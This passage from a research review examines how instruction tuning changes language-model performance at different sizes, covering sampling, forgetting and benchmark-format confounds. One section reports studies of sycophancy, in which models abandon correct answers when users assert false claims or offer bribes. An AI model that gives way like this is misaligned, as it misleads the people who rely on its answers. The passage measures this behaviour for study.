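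With one worked example in the prompt, the biggest MedCalc losses are at 70B and 1 trillion parameters, which reverses the trend. Those results also seem to contain an error. The row for the 0.6B Qwen3 base model is identical to the zero-shot row for the 8B base model, so the 5.0-point gain at 0.6B is unreliable.

### Varied attempts against near-copies

The base and tuned models made their 20 attempts in different ways. For the base models, Munjal and colleagues used CoT decoding, which begins each attempt with a different one of the most probable first tokens and then always picks the most probable next token. This makes the attempts different by design. The tuned models used ordinary random sampling at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature $T$ changes the probability $p_i$ of each token to

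$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.05, sampling raises each token's probability to the power of 20 and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, it chooses the second only about once in 3,300 times. Many of the 20 attempts must have been nearly identical, so a tuned model's pass@20 may be little better than its pass@1.

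The difference matters most when varied guesses are likely to include the right answer. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 10, twenty independent random guesses include it 88% of the time, while twenty copies of one guess include it 10% of the time. On MedCalc's diagnosis questions, the 0.6B Qwen3 base model scored 93.3%, while the tuned Kimi-K2, with more than a thousand times as many parameters, scored 68.3%. The small model is probably not better at clinical reasoning. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try the same sampling method on both versions and leave this to future work.

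Another problem with the zero-shot GSM8K results is that the five largest tuned models scored only 58% to 70% with 20 attempts, while the tuned 0.6B Qwen3 scored 85%. The tuned 70B Llama had the lowest score of all, 58.2%, but reached 91.5% with eight examples in the prompt. Munjal and colleagues take this as a sign that tuned models depend on examples, but the answer format is a simpler explanation. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and their answer into separate fields of a JSON object, while a small helper model extracted the base models' answers from free text. A tuned model that solved the problem but put the wrong thing in the answer field would get no credit.

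The choice of grading program can also change the result. On Math-500, one program scored the tuned 14B Qwen3 10.8 points below its base version, while another scored it only 0.8 points below. At 8B, the first program showed a loss of 12.4 points and the second showed no difference. The gains of the 3B models shrank less under the second program, to 30.6 points for Llama and 11.6 for SmolLM, so tuning helped these two models most on Math-500 under either program.

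The two graders' scores differed even more on Math-Perturb Hard, which alters Math-500 problems so that a memorised method no longer works. The tuned 14B Qwen3 scored 39.8% under one grader and 68.1% under the other. Munjal and colleagues conclude from the tuned models' lower scores on this test that instruction tuning does not produce robust reasoning. But they report no scores for the base models on it, and the altered problems may be harder for both base and tuned models.

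### Losses that appear only with many attempts

Even with fair sampling, a tuned model can do better than its base version on the first attempt but worse over many attempts. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 14 pairs of base and tuned models from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families, with 3B to 35B parameters. The tests required the models to act over several steps, for example by finding and buying a product on the simulated shopping site WebShop. Each model tried every task 128 times.

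To help the base models take part, the researchers gave them simple instructions and accepted looser formatting of their commands. This raised the average pass@32 of eight base models from 15% to 49% on a test of calling software functions. The same changes made tuned models perform worse, so the researchers ran those with each test's standard setup.

Tuned models usually did better with one attempt, but the base models' scores rose faster with further attempts and in most cases overtook them. On WebShop, the 31B Gemma 4 base model solved 88% of the tasks at least once in 128 attempts, and the tuned version solved 56%. Tuning had pushed tasks to the extremes:

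| Result over 128 attempts | Base, 31B | Tuned, 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Tuning can improve results on the first attempt but worsen them over many attempts. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance on every task, and a tuned version always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half. With one attempt, the tuned model leads 50% to 5%. The base model overtakes it at the 14th attempt and solves nearly all the tasks within 128.

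The loss grew with model size. For Gemma 4 on WebShop, the 4B base model had still not overtaken its tuned version after 128 attempts, while the 31B one did so after about three. The researchers report a similar pattern in other families. Their measure of how much a model benefits from retries is

$$A(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\big(\text{pass@}K - \text{pass@}k\big)$$

and the "sharpening tax" is the base model's value minus the tuned model's. They also use a version that divides by the share of first attempts that fail. With 128 attempts, this version of the tax was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and test. With eight attempts or fewer, it was often negative for the smallest models.

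A larger tax doesn't necessarily mean that tuning damages large models more. Oh and colleagues prove that if tuning moves a randomly chosen share $\lambda$ of tasks to one extreme or the other and leaves the rest alone, then

$$A_{\text{base}}(K) - A_{\text{tuned}}(K) = \lambda\, A_{\text{base}}(K)$$

The loss from tuning therefore depends on how much the base model gained from retries. A large base model that can occasionally solve many hard tasks can lose more than a small one that can't solve them, even if tuning affects the same share of tasks in both.

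Tuning does not always cause this loss. In Anthropic's 2022 programming test, the 52B RLHF model beat its base version at every number of attempts up to 100. Oh and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on an instruction-tuned 7B Qwen2.5 model, using the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Ordinary training raised pass@1 from 20.7% to 46.5% but lowered pass@128 from 76.6% to 55.0%. When they raised the sampling temperature during training for puzzles the model kept failing and lowered it for those it had mastered, pass@1 reached 61.1% and pass@128 fell only to 69.7%. The experiment covers only one model size, but it shows that the training method affects how large the loss is.

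### Resistance to false suggestions

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) gives the clearest case in these comparisons of tuning that harms small models and helps large ones. It measures how often models abandon a correct answer under social pressure. The researchers tested 56 models from six families, ranging from 0.3B to 32B parameters. Each question had one true and one false option, and they kept only the questions that the model could answer correctly without pressure. They then added a line in favour of the false option, such as a claim that an expert had endorsed it or an offer of a bribe.

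Their measure is the model's preference for the truth, $S = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false})$. It has the value $S_0$ before the pressure and $S_t$ under it, and the model gives in when $S_t$ drops below zero. With $\Delta = S_t - S_0$ for the effect of the pressure, the difference between a tuned model and its base version splits into two parts:

$$S_t^{\text{tuned}} - S_t^{\text{base}} = \big(S_0^{\text{tuned}} - S_0^{\text{base}}\big) + \big(\Delta^{\text{tuned}} - \Delta^{\text{base}}\big)$$

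Tuning can help by strengthening the model's initial preference for the truth or by making pressure less effective. For example, a hypothetical base model with $S_0 = 2$ gives in when pressure lowers its preference by 3. A large tuned model with $S_0 = 12$ can withstand pressure that lowers its preference by 6. But a small tuned model with $S_0 = 3$ gives in when pressure lowers its preference by 5, and it may give in more often than its base version because tuning increased the effect of pressure more than it increased the initial preference.

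De Marez and colleagues compared 23 pairs of base and tuned models under whichever kind of pressure affected each model most. The tuned version was more resistant in 17 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4B parameters or fewer, and the other was the 14B Qwen3. Among pairs below 7B, tuning typically raised the rate of giving in by 42 percentage points where it made things worse and lowered it by 9 where it helped.

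Most of the benefit of tuning came from a stronger initial preference for the truth. From the smallest to the largest model in a family, this preference grew 2.7 times as much in tuned models as in base models. In models with 2B parameters or fewer, tuning increased the preference modestly, and the pressure shifted tuned models more than base models, even after adjusting for the tuned models' wider range of preferences.

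This result comes from 23 pairs of base and tuned models in six families, so it is less likely than most to reflect one unusual model. But tuning went from harmful to helpful and stayed helpful as size increased only in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. In the other four families, its effect switched back and forth. The test also covers only a forced choice between two options, so it may not predict how often a model would give in during an ordinary conversation.

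### Predicting human-written stories

In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) gave models the beginning of a short story from *The New Yorker*. The study compared the surprisal, or negative log-probability, that each model assigned to the writer's next sentence with the surprisal it assigned to its own continuation. A human-to-model ratio of 2 means that the writer's sentence had twice the surprisal of the model's continuation.

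| Model | Ratio, base | Ratio, tuned | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7B | 2.18 | 3.01 | 38% |
| OLMo 2, 13B | 2.19 | 2.48 | 13% |
| OLMo 2, 32B | 2.15 | 2.32 | 8% |
| OLMo 3, 7B | 2.20 | 3.30 | 50% |
| OLMo 3, 32B | 2.15 | 2.99 | 39% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 2.21 | 3.90 | 76% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 2.15 | 3.29 | 53% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 2.33 | 3.60 | 55% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 2.17 | 2.13 | −2% |
| Mistral Small, 24B | 2.12 | 2.07 | −2% |

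The base models have similar ratios at every size. Tuning raised the ratio in most families, and in both generations of OLMo the increase was smaller for larger models. Sui reports that the increase also shrinks steadily with size in Gemma 3, but it is slightly larger at 27B than at 12B.

The ratio depends on more than how well a model predicts human writing. It also rises if the model's own sentences become more predictable, as they would if tuning concentrated the model on a few likely continuations. Oh and colleagues found a similar narrowing in Gemma 4, where it did more harm in larger models. The two results are compatible, because a larger model can write more varied prose after tuning than a smaller one and still lose more solutions to hard tasks.

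### Forecasts of growth that suddenly stops

Tuning did more harm to a larger model on one kind of forecast. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) simulated epidemics in which cases grow exponentially until a public-health measure makes them fall. The models received only the numbers from the rising phase and had to forecast later values. Each forecast gave a range of values with probabilities attached, such as a level that the outcome should stay below 90% of the time.

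The score compares the whole forecast with the outcome $y$:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\big)^2\,dz$$

$F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$, and $\mathbf{1}[z \ge y]$ is 1 if $z$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecast scores zero. High forecasts score very badly when growth stops. If the outcome is 100 cases, a forecast 10% chance of more than a million by itself adds about 10,000 to the error.

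Merrill and colleagues tested the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 at 70B and 405B on 100 simulated epidemics to separate the effects of size and tuning. Tuning increased the error at least tenfold in 41% of the epidemics at 70B and in 63% at 405B at the longest forecast range, 210 steps ahead. The typical forecast changed little at 70B but became much worse at 405B. On 100 control series with steady linear growth and no crash, tuning never increased the error that much.

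A tenfold increase in error can come from a small difference in judgement, because exponential growth magnifies such differences. If cases double every 10 steps, a forecast that lets the growth run for 33 more steps ends up about ten times as high. The models had no information that the growth would end, or when. Merrill and colleagues think that more capable models forecast worse here because they recognise the exponential trend better, a skill that usually helps, and commit to it too strongly. Tuning may strengthen that tendency, but the comparison covers only two model sizes and doesn't show which part of Meta's tuning was responsible.

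### Reliance on written reasoning

Tuning appears to have little effect on how heavily the larger Qwen3 models rely on their written reasoning. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) used puzzles in which the model tracks four letters as they swap places between four boxes, writing the full arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one of these arrangements with a wrong one and checked whether the rest of the answer followed from the mistake. If it did, the model was relying on the written steps. The puzzles suit this test because, without written steps, none of the models did better than chance on puzzles with four or more swaps.

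The table gives the share of answers that followed the false step, counting only problems where the model's own steps were correct up to that point. It also shows accuracy on unaltered puzzles with 24 swaps.

| Size | Followed the false step, base | Tuned | Accuracy with 24 swaps, base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.389 | 0.435 | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| 1.7B | 0.583 | 0.861 | 3.0% | 44.7% |
| 4B | 0.934 | 0.912 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
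| 8B | 0.934 | 0.941 | 84.7% | 69.3% |
| 14B | 0.973 | 0.996 | 97.7% | 99.7% |

At 4B and above, tuning changed the model's reliance on its steps by less than 0.03. The only large change was at 1.7B, where the model also became much better at the puzzles. Xin concludes that tuning increases reliance only where it makes a weak model more capable. Reliance was already above 0.9 at 4B, so it also had little room to rise.

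Accuracy followed a different pattern. Tuning helped most at 1.7B. It hardly helped the 0.6B model, which couldn't do the task, or the 4B and 14B models, which already could. Comparing only the 0.6B and 14B models would have missed the peak at 1.7B. In the first Tülu study, MMLU gains across the four 7B-sized base models also rose and then fell as the base model improved. The drop at 8B doesn't fit this pattern, and the reason isn't clear from Xin's results.

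### The best tuned version of each base model

Comparing each base model with all its tuned versions, whoever made them, avoids relying on a single developer's recipe. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this with about 7,000 models and six benchmarks in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of tuned models exceed. Pretraining compute increases with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

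Tuning brought the largest gains on advanced mathematics and on following precise instructions, and much smaller gains on general knowledge, graduate-level science, BBH and MuSR (a test of multi-step reasoning over long stories). Zhang and colleagues report that this ordering held across the range of compute they observed. The best available gain therefore seems to depend heavily on the kind of task, and the small gains on MuSR are not good evidence that larger models benefit more from tuning there.

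The best tuned version is hard to compare across sizes because some base models have many more versions than others. Zhang and colleagues' data include 633 models made from the 8B Llama 3 up to March 2025, but only 26 from the 70B one in the first period and fewer than ten in each later period. The best of 633 versions should beat the best of a few dozen even if tuning works equally well at both sizes. This is one reason the researchers use the top 2% instead of the single best score for their main estimates, though they use the best version of each base model to measure the improvement from tuning.

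Release dates also make a large difference. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a top tuned model with 13B parameters would have scored about 3% on advanced mathematics at the start of the period they studied and about 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the estimate rose from 15% to 52%. A reader comparing an older small model with a newer large one could therefore easily mistake two years of better training for an effect of size.

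### Why released pairs can't isolate the effect of size

Suppose a developer tunes a small model of size $N_1$ with recipe $R_1$ and a large one of size $N_2$ with recipe $R_2$. The difference between their gains is

$$G(N_2,R_2) - G(N_1,R_1) = \big[G(N_2,R_1) - G(N_1,R_1)\big] + \big[G(N_2,R_2) - G(N_2,R_1)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of size and the second is the effect of the recipe. Testing the released models gives only the total. Separating the two effects would require a version of the large model tuned with the small model's recipe, and that version usually doesn't exist.

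The training recipe can matter more than model size. In Sui's results, tuning raised the ratio by 8% for the 32B OLMo 2 and by 39% for the 32B OLMo 3. Both models come from the same institute, yet the difference between them is about as large as the difference between the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo 2. Tuning had almost no effect on the ratio for the 8B Llama 3.1 but raised it by more than half for the 27B Gemma 3. Sui suggests that Gemma's increase may be due to its developers training the models to imitate larger ones.

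Developers have good reasons to use different training recipes at different sizes, such as distillation for a small model and more reinforcement learning for their largest one. If the small model gained more on mathematics, the cause could be the model it was distilled from rather than its size. Developers rarely publish enough detail to check. Oh and colleagues describe their comparison of released models as observational for this reason, and Munjal and colleagues say that theirs can't identify which part of tuning caused a change.

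The base models may also differ in how they were trained. Larger models in a family have often been trained on more text, and some developers now include instruction-style text in pretraining, so a base score may already include some of the benefit of tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that base models with more pretraining compute sometimes scored lower than those with less, while the best scores after tuning rose more consistently. An unusually low base score makes the gain from tuning look large even if the tuned model's score is ordinary.

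Many of these trends involve only two or three sizes from one family. If size had no effect and the gains at three sizes fell in a random order, they would still rise or fall steadily with size one time in three. Comparing more pairs of base and tuned models would help, but more tests of the same models can't fix this, because the same differences in training would affect every test.

Of the six families that De Marez and colleagues tested, only OLMo 2 has separate releases of the base, instruction-tuned, DPO and final models at matched sizes. Researchers could compare these to find out which stage changes the result at each size, but they would still need to check whether the developers used the same data and settings throughout.

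## Whether larger models forget less when they are tuned

Bai and colleagues thought forgetting helped explain why RLHF made their small models less capable and their large ones more so. Tuning can turn right answers into wrong ones and wrong answers into right ones. If $F$ is the share of questions that only the base model gets right, and $L$ is the share that only the tuned model gets right, the gain is

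$$G = L - F$$

If large models forget less, $F$ shrinks with size, and the gain grows unless $L$ shrinks too.

### Measuring forgetting

Most studies measure forgetting as the fall in a model's average score, which is $F - L$, where $F$ is the share of questions that go from right to wrong after tuning and $L$ is the share that go from wrong to right. This can miss a lot of forgetting, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and after tuning it gets 12 of those wrong and 12 of the other 40 right. Its score is still 60, but it has lost a fifth of its right answers.

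*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* compares the answers question by question instead. On a multiple-choice test some of the changes are luck, so it subtracts an estimate of these. With $k$ options per question, and scores of $a_0$ before tuning and $a_1$ after it (as fractions), the corrected figure is

$$F_{\text{corrected}} = F - \frac{(1-a_0)(1-a_1)}{k-1}$$

The base model's lucky guesses make up a share $(1-a_0)/(k-1)$ of the questions, and the formula assumes that the tuned model gets a fraction $1-a_1$ of these wrong. In the example, with four options, the correction is 5.3 points, which leaves 6.7 points of forgetting. The correction also lowers $L$ by 5.3 points, so the gain doesn't change.

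Losses and gains also offset each other in real models. When Qwen's developers trained the 7B Qwen2.5 base model further on code, it lost 7.6 points on questions it had previously answered correctly and gained 6.2 points on questions it had previously answered incorrectly, so its average score fell by only about 1.4 points.

Both measures count an answer as forgotten even if the model still has the knowledge and merely fails to produce it.

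### Evidence from image models

The clearest evidence that larger models forget less comes from image classification. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, pretrained vision transformers and ResNets on about 14 million labelled images. They then trained each model to distinguish five classes of small photographs, such as cats and aeroplanes, followed by five other classes. While learning the later classes, a transformer with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% accuracy on the earlier ones, and one with 86.7 million lost less than half a percent.

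The benefit of size depended on pretraining. ResNets trained from scratch forgot roughly the same amount at every size. They also forgot more than pretrained ResNets that the researchers had undertrained to match their starting accuracy, so higher starting accuracy was not the only reason pretrained models forgot less.

As a possible mechanism, Ramasesh and colleagues point to overlap between the model's internal representations of different classes. A simplified model shows why overlap could matter. Suppose the output is $w \cdot f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is a list of features of the input and $w$ is a list of weights. A training step on an example $x_B$ adds some multiple $c$ of $f(x_B)$ to the weights, which changes the output for an older example $x_A$ by

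$$c\, f(x_B) \cdot f(x_A)$$

If the two sets of features are orthogonal, this product is zero and the old output stays the same. The researchers' measure of overlap is based on the same products. Overlap averaged 0.907 between classes in a ResNet trained from scratch and 0.466 in a pretrained one of the same size. Among pretrained models, both overlap and forgetting fell as size increased. This suggests that lower overlap may reduce forgetting, but the researchers didn't vary overlap separately from size and pretraining, and they call overlap a partial explanation.

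Another test in the same paper is more like instruction tuning. It measured how much accuracy the models lost on their pretraining task. The table gives accuracy on that task before and after training on the small photographs or on pictures of house numbers.

| Model | Before | After small photographs | After house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 5.7M | 27.2 | 18.6 | 0.9 |
| Transformer, 19.6M | 37.0 | 32.2 | 7.8 |
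| Transformer, 86.7M | 47.7 | 43.0 | 30.2 |
| ResNet, 14.0M | 37.9 | 12.3 | 0.0 |
| ResNet, 62.6M | 44.6 | 20.8 | 0.3 |

The largest transformer kept the most, but it still lost more than a third of its accuracy after training on house numbers. Both ResNets lost almost all of theirs. Size helped, but how much depended on the network's design and on how unfamiliar the new images were.

The paper's evidence on language models is preliminary. Ramasesh and colleagues trained models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters on film reviews, then on Wikipedia. The best combined performance on the two kinds of text improved with size. But larger models predict both kinds better anyway, so this alone doesn't show that they forgot less.

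### Why forgetting seemed to grow from 1B to 7B

In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) found instead that larger models forgot more. They trained four sizes of BLOOMZ on five narrow tasks, one after another: simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions, explaining how two sentences relate, and writing headlines. After each task they measured the fall in other abilities as a percentage of the starting score, then averaged over the five stages. The average fall on MMLU rose steadily with model size, from 9.5% at 1.1B to 18.4% at 7.1B.

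Much of that rise comes from how forgetting is measured. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that has forgotten everything still scores about 25. A drop to 25 is a fall of 8% for the 1.1B model, which started at 27.2, and 24% for the 7.1B model, which started at 33.1. The larger model can therefore show more forgetting simply because it started further above chance.

The table shows the paper's scores before the first task and after the last, and adds the share of the score above 25 that each model lost. The reading test, RACE, also has four options.

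| Size | MMLU, before | After | Share lost | Reading, before | After | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 27.2 | 23.8 | All | 36.8 | 27.3 | 81% |
| 1.7B | 28.7 | 24.5 | All | 42.7 | 30.1 | 71% |
| 3B | 30.0 | 24.3 | All | 48.3 | 31.4 | 73% |
| 7.1B | 33.1 | 25.6 | 92% | 48.8 | 33.1 | 66% |

The largest model forgot slightly less than the others by this measure. Luo and colleagues also suggest that higher starting scores may explain their result, since all the models ended up close to guessing on MMLU. Final scores that low make the experiment a poor test of which size resists forgetting better.

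Training length may matter too. The BLOOMZ models were trained for three passes over data that included 100,000 examples, while the image models in the main experiment were trained for only 500 steps on each task. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), which studies forgetting in very large networks, cites evidence that longer training can eliminate the benefit of size. Its own results suggest that forgetting depends heavily on whether a network's internal features change during training or stay nearly fixed.

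Among models of the same size, the breadth of earlier tuning made a large difference to how much they forgot. After the five tasks, LLaMA 7B fell from 37.3 to 24.1 on MMLU. Alpaca 7B, which is LLaMA after general instruction tuning, fell less, from 39.3 to 29.9. Training on one narrow task after another seems to cause much more forgetting than the broad mixtures used for FLAN or Tülu, so results like these probably overstate the forgetting from ordinary instruction tuning.

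### Forgetting question by question, from 3B to 32B

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting* has more relevant evidence because it compares versions of models that people use. The next table covers three groups of models. Qwen made two of the groups by tuning its general and coding base models on instructions. The third group, s1.1, consists of Qwen2.5 instruction models that another team trained further on a small set of worked reasoning examples. "Known before" is the share of questions the starting model answered correctly. All the figures are corrected for lucky guesses, and the shares and net changes are calculated from the paper's totals.

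| Tuned model | Known before | Forgotten | Share of known | Newly right | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 50.2 | 8.5 | 17% | 10.5 | +2.0 |
| 7B | 58.6 | 8.2 | 14% | 11.0 | +2.8 |
| 14B | 69.7 | 8.0 | 11% | 8.9 | +0.9 |
| 32B | 72.3 | 6.7 | 9% | 8.2 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 48.2 | 13.0 | 27% | 7.4 | −5.6 |
| 7B | 57.6 | 10.9 | 19% | 9.3 | −1.6 |
| 14B | 66.2 | 8.9 | 13% | 8.6 | −0.3 |
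| 32B | 72.2 | 8.4 | 12% | 7.6 | −0.8 |
| s1.1, 7B | 62.1 | 7.7 | 12% | 9.1 | +1.4 |
| 14B | 71.3 | 5.3 | 7% | 7.2 | +1.9 |
| 32B | 74.3 | 3.9 | 5% | 6.2 | +2.3 |

In all three groups, larger models forgot less, even though they had more to forget. The s1.1 models come closest to being tuned with the same recipe at several sizes, while Qwen may have tuned its own models differently at each size.

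Larger models forget less on some kinds of question but not on others. In the general Qwen2.5 models, forgetting on logic questions fell from 10.9 points at 3B to 4.6 at 32B, but forgetting on a small group of questions about sport and films rose from 11.7 points to 15.2.

The correction for luck is also too small. It treats a question the base model guessed correctly as no more likely than any other to go wrong later. But if the tuned model still doesn't know the answer, it will probably guess wrong. Suppose tuning changes nothing, and a model that knows a share $s$ of the answers guesses the rest afresh on a test with four options. The corrected measure would still show forgetting of

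$$\tfrac{3}{16}\,s(1-s)$$

By this formula, luck could account for 4.7 points of forgetting in the 3B Qwen2.5 and 3.8 in the 32B, and so for up to half of the 1.8-point difference between them. The effect of luck is probably smaller, since a model often repeats the same wrong guess. INTELLECT-2, a 32B model that the paper suggests further training may have barely changed, showed only 1.3 points of forgetting, while the formula gives 3.1. Even with the full estimate for luck subtracted, the share of known answers forgotten falls from about 8% at 3B to 4% at 32B.

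### Fixed recipes at several sizes

Experiments that gave models of different sizes the same training support less clearly the claim that larger models forget less. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4B to 80B parameters. Each was trained for one pass on the same legal or medical mixture, using either further instruction tuning or DPO. The paper counted any harmful change in behaviour as forgetting, and found no consistent relation between forgetting and model size. Instruction tuning caused the most forgetting. DPO caused less, and when applied after instruction tuning it could restore some of what had been lost.

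Their results also depend heavily on the choice of test. After legal training, the 80B Qwen model's scores rose by 0.4% on a knowledge test and 0.7% on instruction following, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. Even a very large model can forget a lot in an area that the tuning data cover poorly. The 70B Tülu 2 model's losses on questions in 11 languages fit this pattern.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked at how much a model has to forget to reach a given level on a new task. They trained 3B, 7B and 14B Qwen2.5 models on science questions with supervised tuning, trying many training settings at each size. The larger models began with better general abilities, but models of every size lost a substantial part of those abilities when they reached high accuracy on the science questions, and the trade-off was essentially the same across sizes.

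This may be compatible with the s1.1 results, where the larger models forgot less but also gained fewer new right answers. Perhaps the same training changed them less. If so, a large model would forget less when trained on a fixed dataset, but not when trained until it has learned a fixed amount.

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* fits a formula that predicts a model's loss on pretraining text after tuning. The formula uses the model's size, the number of tuning tokens and the share of pretraining text mixed into the tuning data. In one check of how well it extrapolates, the largest model used for fitting had 334 million parameters, far fewer than the models in the early reports had when tuning began to improve performance instead of reducing it.

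### Reinforcement learning and distance from the starting model

The training method seems to affect forgetting more consistently than model size does. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared supervised tuning with reinforcement learning on Llama models of 1B and 8B and Qwen models of 1.5B and 7B. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested it on the other tasks. Supervised tuning caused more forgetting at all four sizes. Reinforcement learning reached similar or better scores on the new task in most cases, without noticeable losses on the other tasks.

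The main reason reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised tuning appears to be that it trains a model on answers the model has just written. Removing the drift penalty made little difference in most runs. Supervised tuning on the model's own correct answers still caused forgetting when the researchers collected those answers only once, before training. Collecting new answers at the start of each pass over the data reduced the forgetting substantially.

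Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a 3B model, and offer an explanation based on how far training moves the model from its starting point. For example, suppose a model gives a wrong answer 50% of the time, a right answer in its usual wording 40%, and a right answer in an unusual wording 10%. Rewarding right answers can eliminate the wrong answer and keep the other two in the same proportion, at 80% and 20%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model is then $\log 2 \approx 0.7$. Supervised tuning on examples that all use the unusual wording also eliminates the wrong answer, but it pushes the unusual wording towards 100%, where the divergence is larger, at $\log 10 \approx 2.3$.

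In the language model experiments, a curve based on the divergence between the starting and tuned models on the new task, calculated with the two models in the opposite order, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. For a small image classifier, the researchers could calculate which correct answers were closest to the original model's behaviour. Supervised tuning on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting because it tends to keep the model close to where it started.

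This suggests that small models could forget more even if size has no direct effect, because the same settings can move them further from their starting points. Gao and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues both found this difference in movement. Nobody has tested whether models of different sizes forget equally when they move the same distance.

But reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve more. The 175B InstructGPT model lost more after RLHF than after instruction tuning alone. Chen and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded answers that a program could check, while InstructGPT was trained with a reward model. A stronger drift penalty didn't restore the 1.3B InstructGPT model's scores, so drift on the training prompts can't be the whole explanation.

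### What forgetting can and cannot explain

Forgetting is a reasonable explanation for part of the loss in Anthropic's small RLHF models, and possibly for the loss in FLAN's small models. Qwen2.5-Coder shows the same pattern in newer models, where tuning lowered the 3B model's score by 5.6 points and the 32B model's by less than one. Forgetting probably also contributed to InstructGPT's losses, since mixing in pretraining text reversed many of them. But those losses were largest at 175B, the opposite of what we would expect if larger models generally forgot less.

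Less forgetting can't explain a gain at large sizes, because it can bring a loss closer to zero but can't produce new right answers. If a model forgets nothing, $F$ is zero and its gain is $L$, the share of questions it newly gets right. The 14B and 32B coding models forgot much less than the 3B one and still ended slightly below their base versions.

Forgetting can still affect how the gain changes with size. From 7B to 32B, the s1.1 models' new right answers fell from 9.1 to 6.2 points, but forgetting fell faster, so the net gain rose from 1.4 to 2.3 points. Anthropic's 13B and 52B models must also have gained more right answers than they lost in zero-shot tests, though their base versions could probably already give many of the new answers with examples in the prompt.

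## How prompts, answer formats and training settings change the measured gain

The measured gain may vary with model size partly because of how researchers test and tune the models. A test can require an answer format that a base model never learned to produce, and the same training settings can suit some model sizes better than others.

### Tests that base models cannot take

*ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can follow strict rules about timing and exact copying. In one task, the model receives a download link that soon expires and must use it in time without changing a character. The model can act only by writing a tool call, a request in a fixed format that another program can run. Each model tried 33 tasks three times.

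| Family | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0% at 1.5B, 7B, 32B and 72B | 0% at 1.5B, 7B and 32B, 23.2% at 72B |
| Ministral 3 | 0% at 3B, 8B and 14B | 6.1% at 3B, 19.2% at 8B, 28.3% at 14B |
| Qwen3.5 | 0% at 4B and 9B | 0% at 4B, 56.6% at 9B |

Every base model scored zero. The researchers say this is because base models have no tool-call format or chat template (the layout that separates the user's turns from the model's), so they produced only ordinary text.

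If the base score is zero at every size, the gain equals the tuned model's score, so the benchmark can't show whether larger models gain more from tuning or only score higher after it. The zeros also hide any differences in ability between the base models. The simple instructions and looser formatting that helped Oh and colleagues' base models might have raised some of these base scores.

Learning the format isn't enough to pass. The tuned 4B Qwen3.5 wrote valid tool calls but gave up after one or two failed attempts.

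The sudden jumps in the two Qwen families may not be entirely due to size, because the models ran on different servers, which can handle tool calls differently. Wang, He and colleagues list one hosting service for the tuned Qwen2.5 models up to 32B and another for the 72B. For the tuned Qwen3.5 models, they list a local server for the 4B and a hosting service for the 9B. The tuned Ministral models all ran on the same service, and their scores rise steadily with size.

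### Choosing an answer by letter

A milder version of the same problem affects multiple-choice tests. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about what the Earth's core is mostly made of. In the letter format, the prompt lists basalt, iron, magma and quartz as A to D, and the model has to produce "B". In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester compares the probabilities the model gives to "basalt", "iron" and the other answers. Testers usually adjust these probabilities because longer answers tend to have lower ones.

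Gu and colleagues recommend allowing both formats because smaller base models often need the cloze format, while larger ones can use the answer letters. They also collected published ARC-Challenge scores for the same base models. The scores below all come from prompts with 25 worked examples.

| Base model | Cloze | Letters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 53.1 | 53.7 | +0.6 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 59.4 | 67.6 | +8.2 |
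| Llama 3, 8B | 60.2 | 78.6 | +18.4 |

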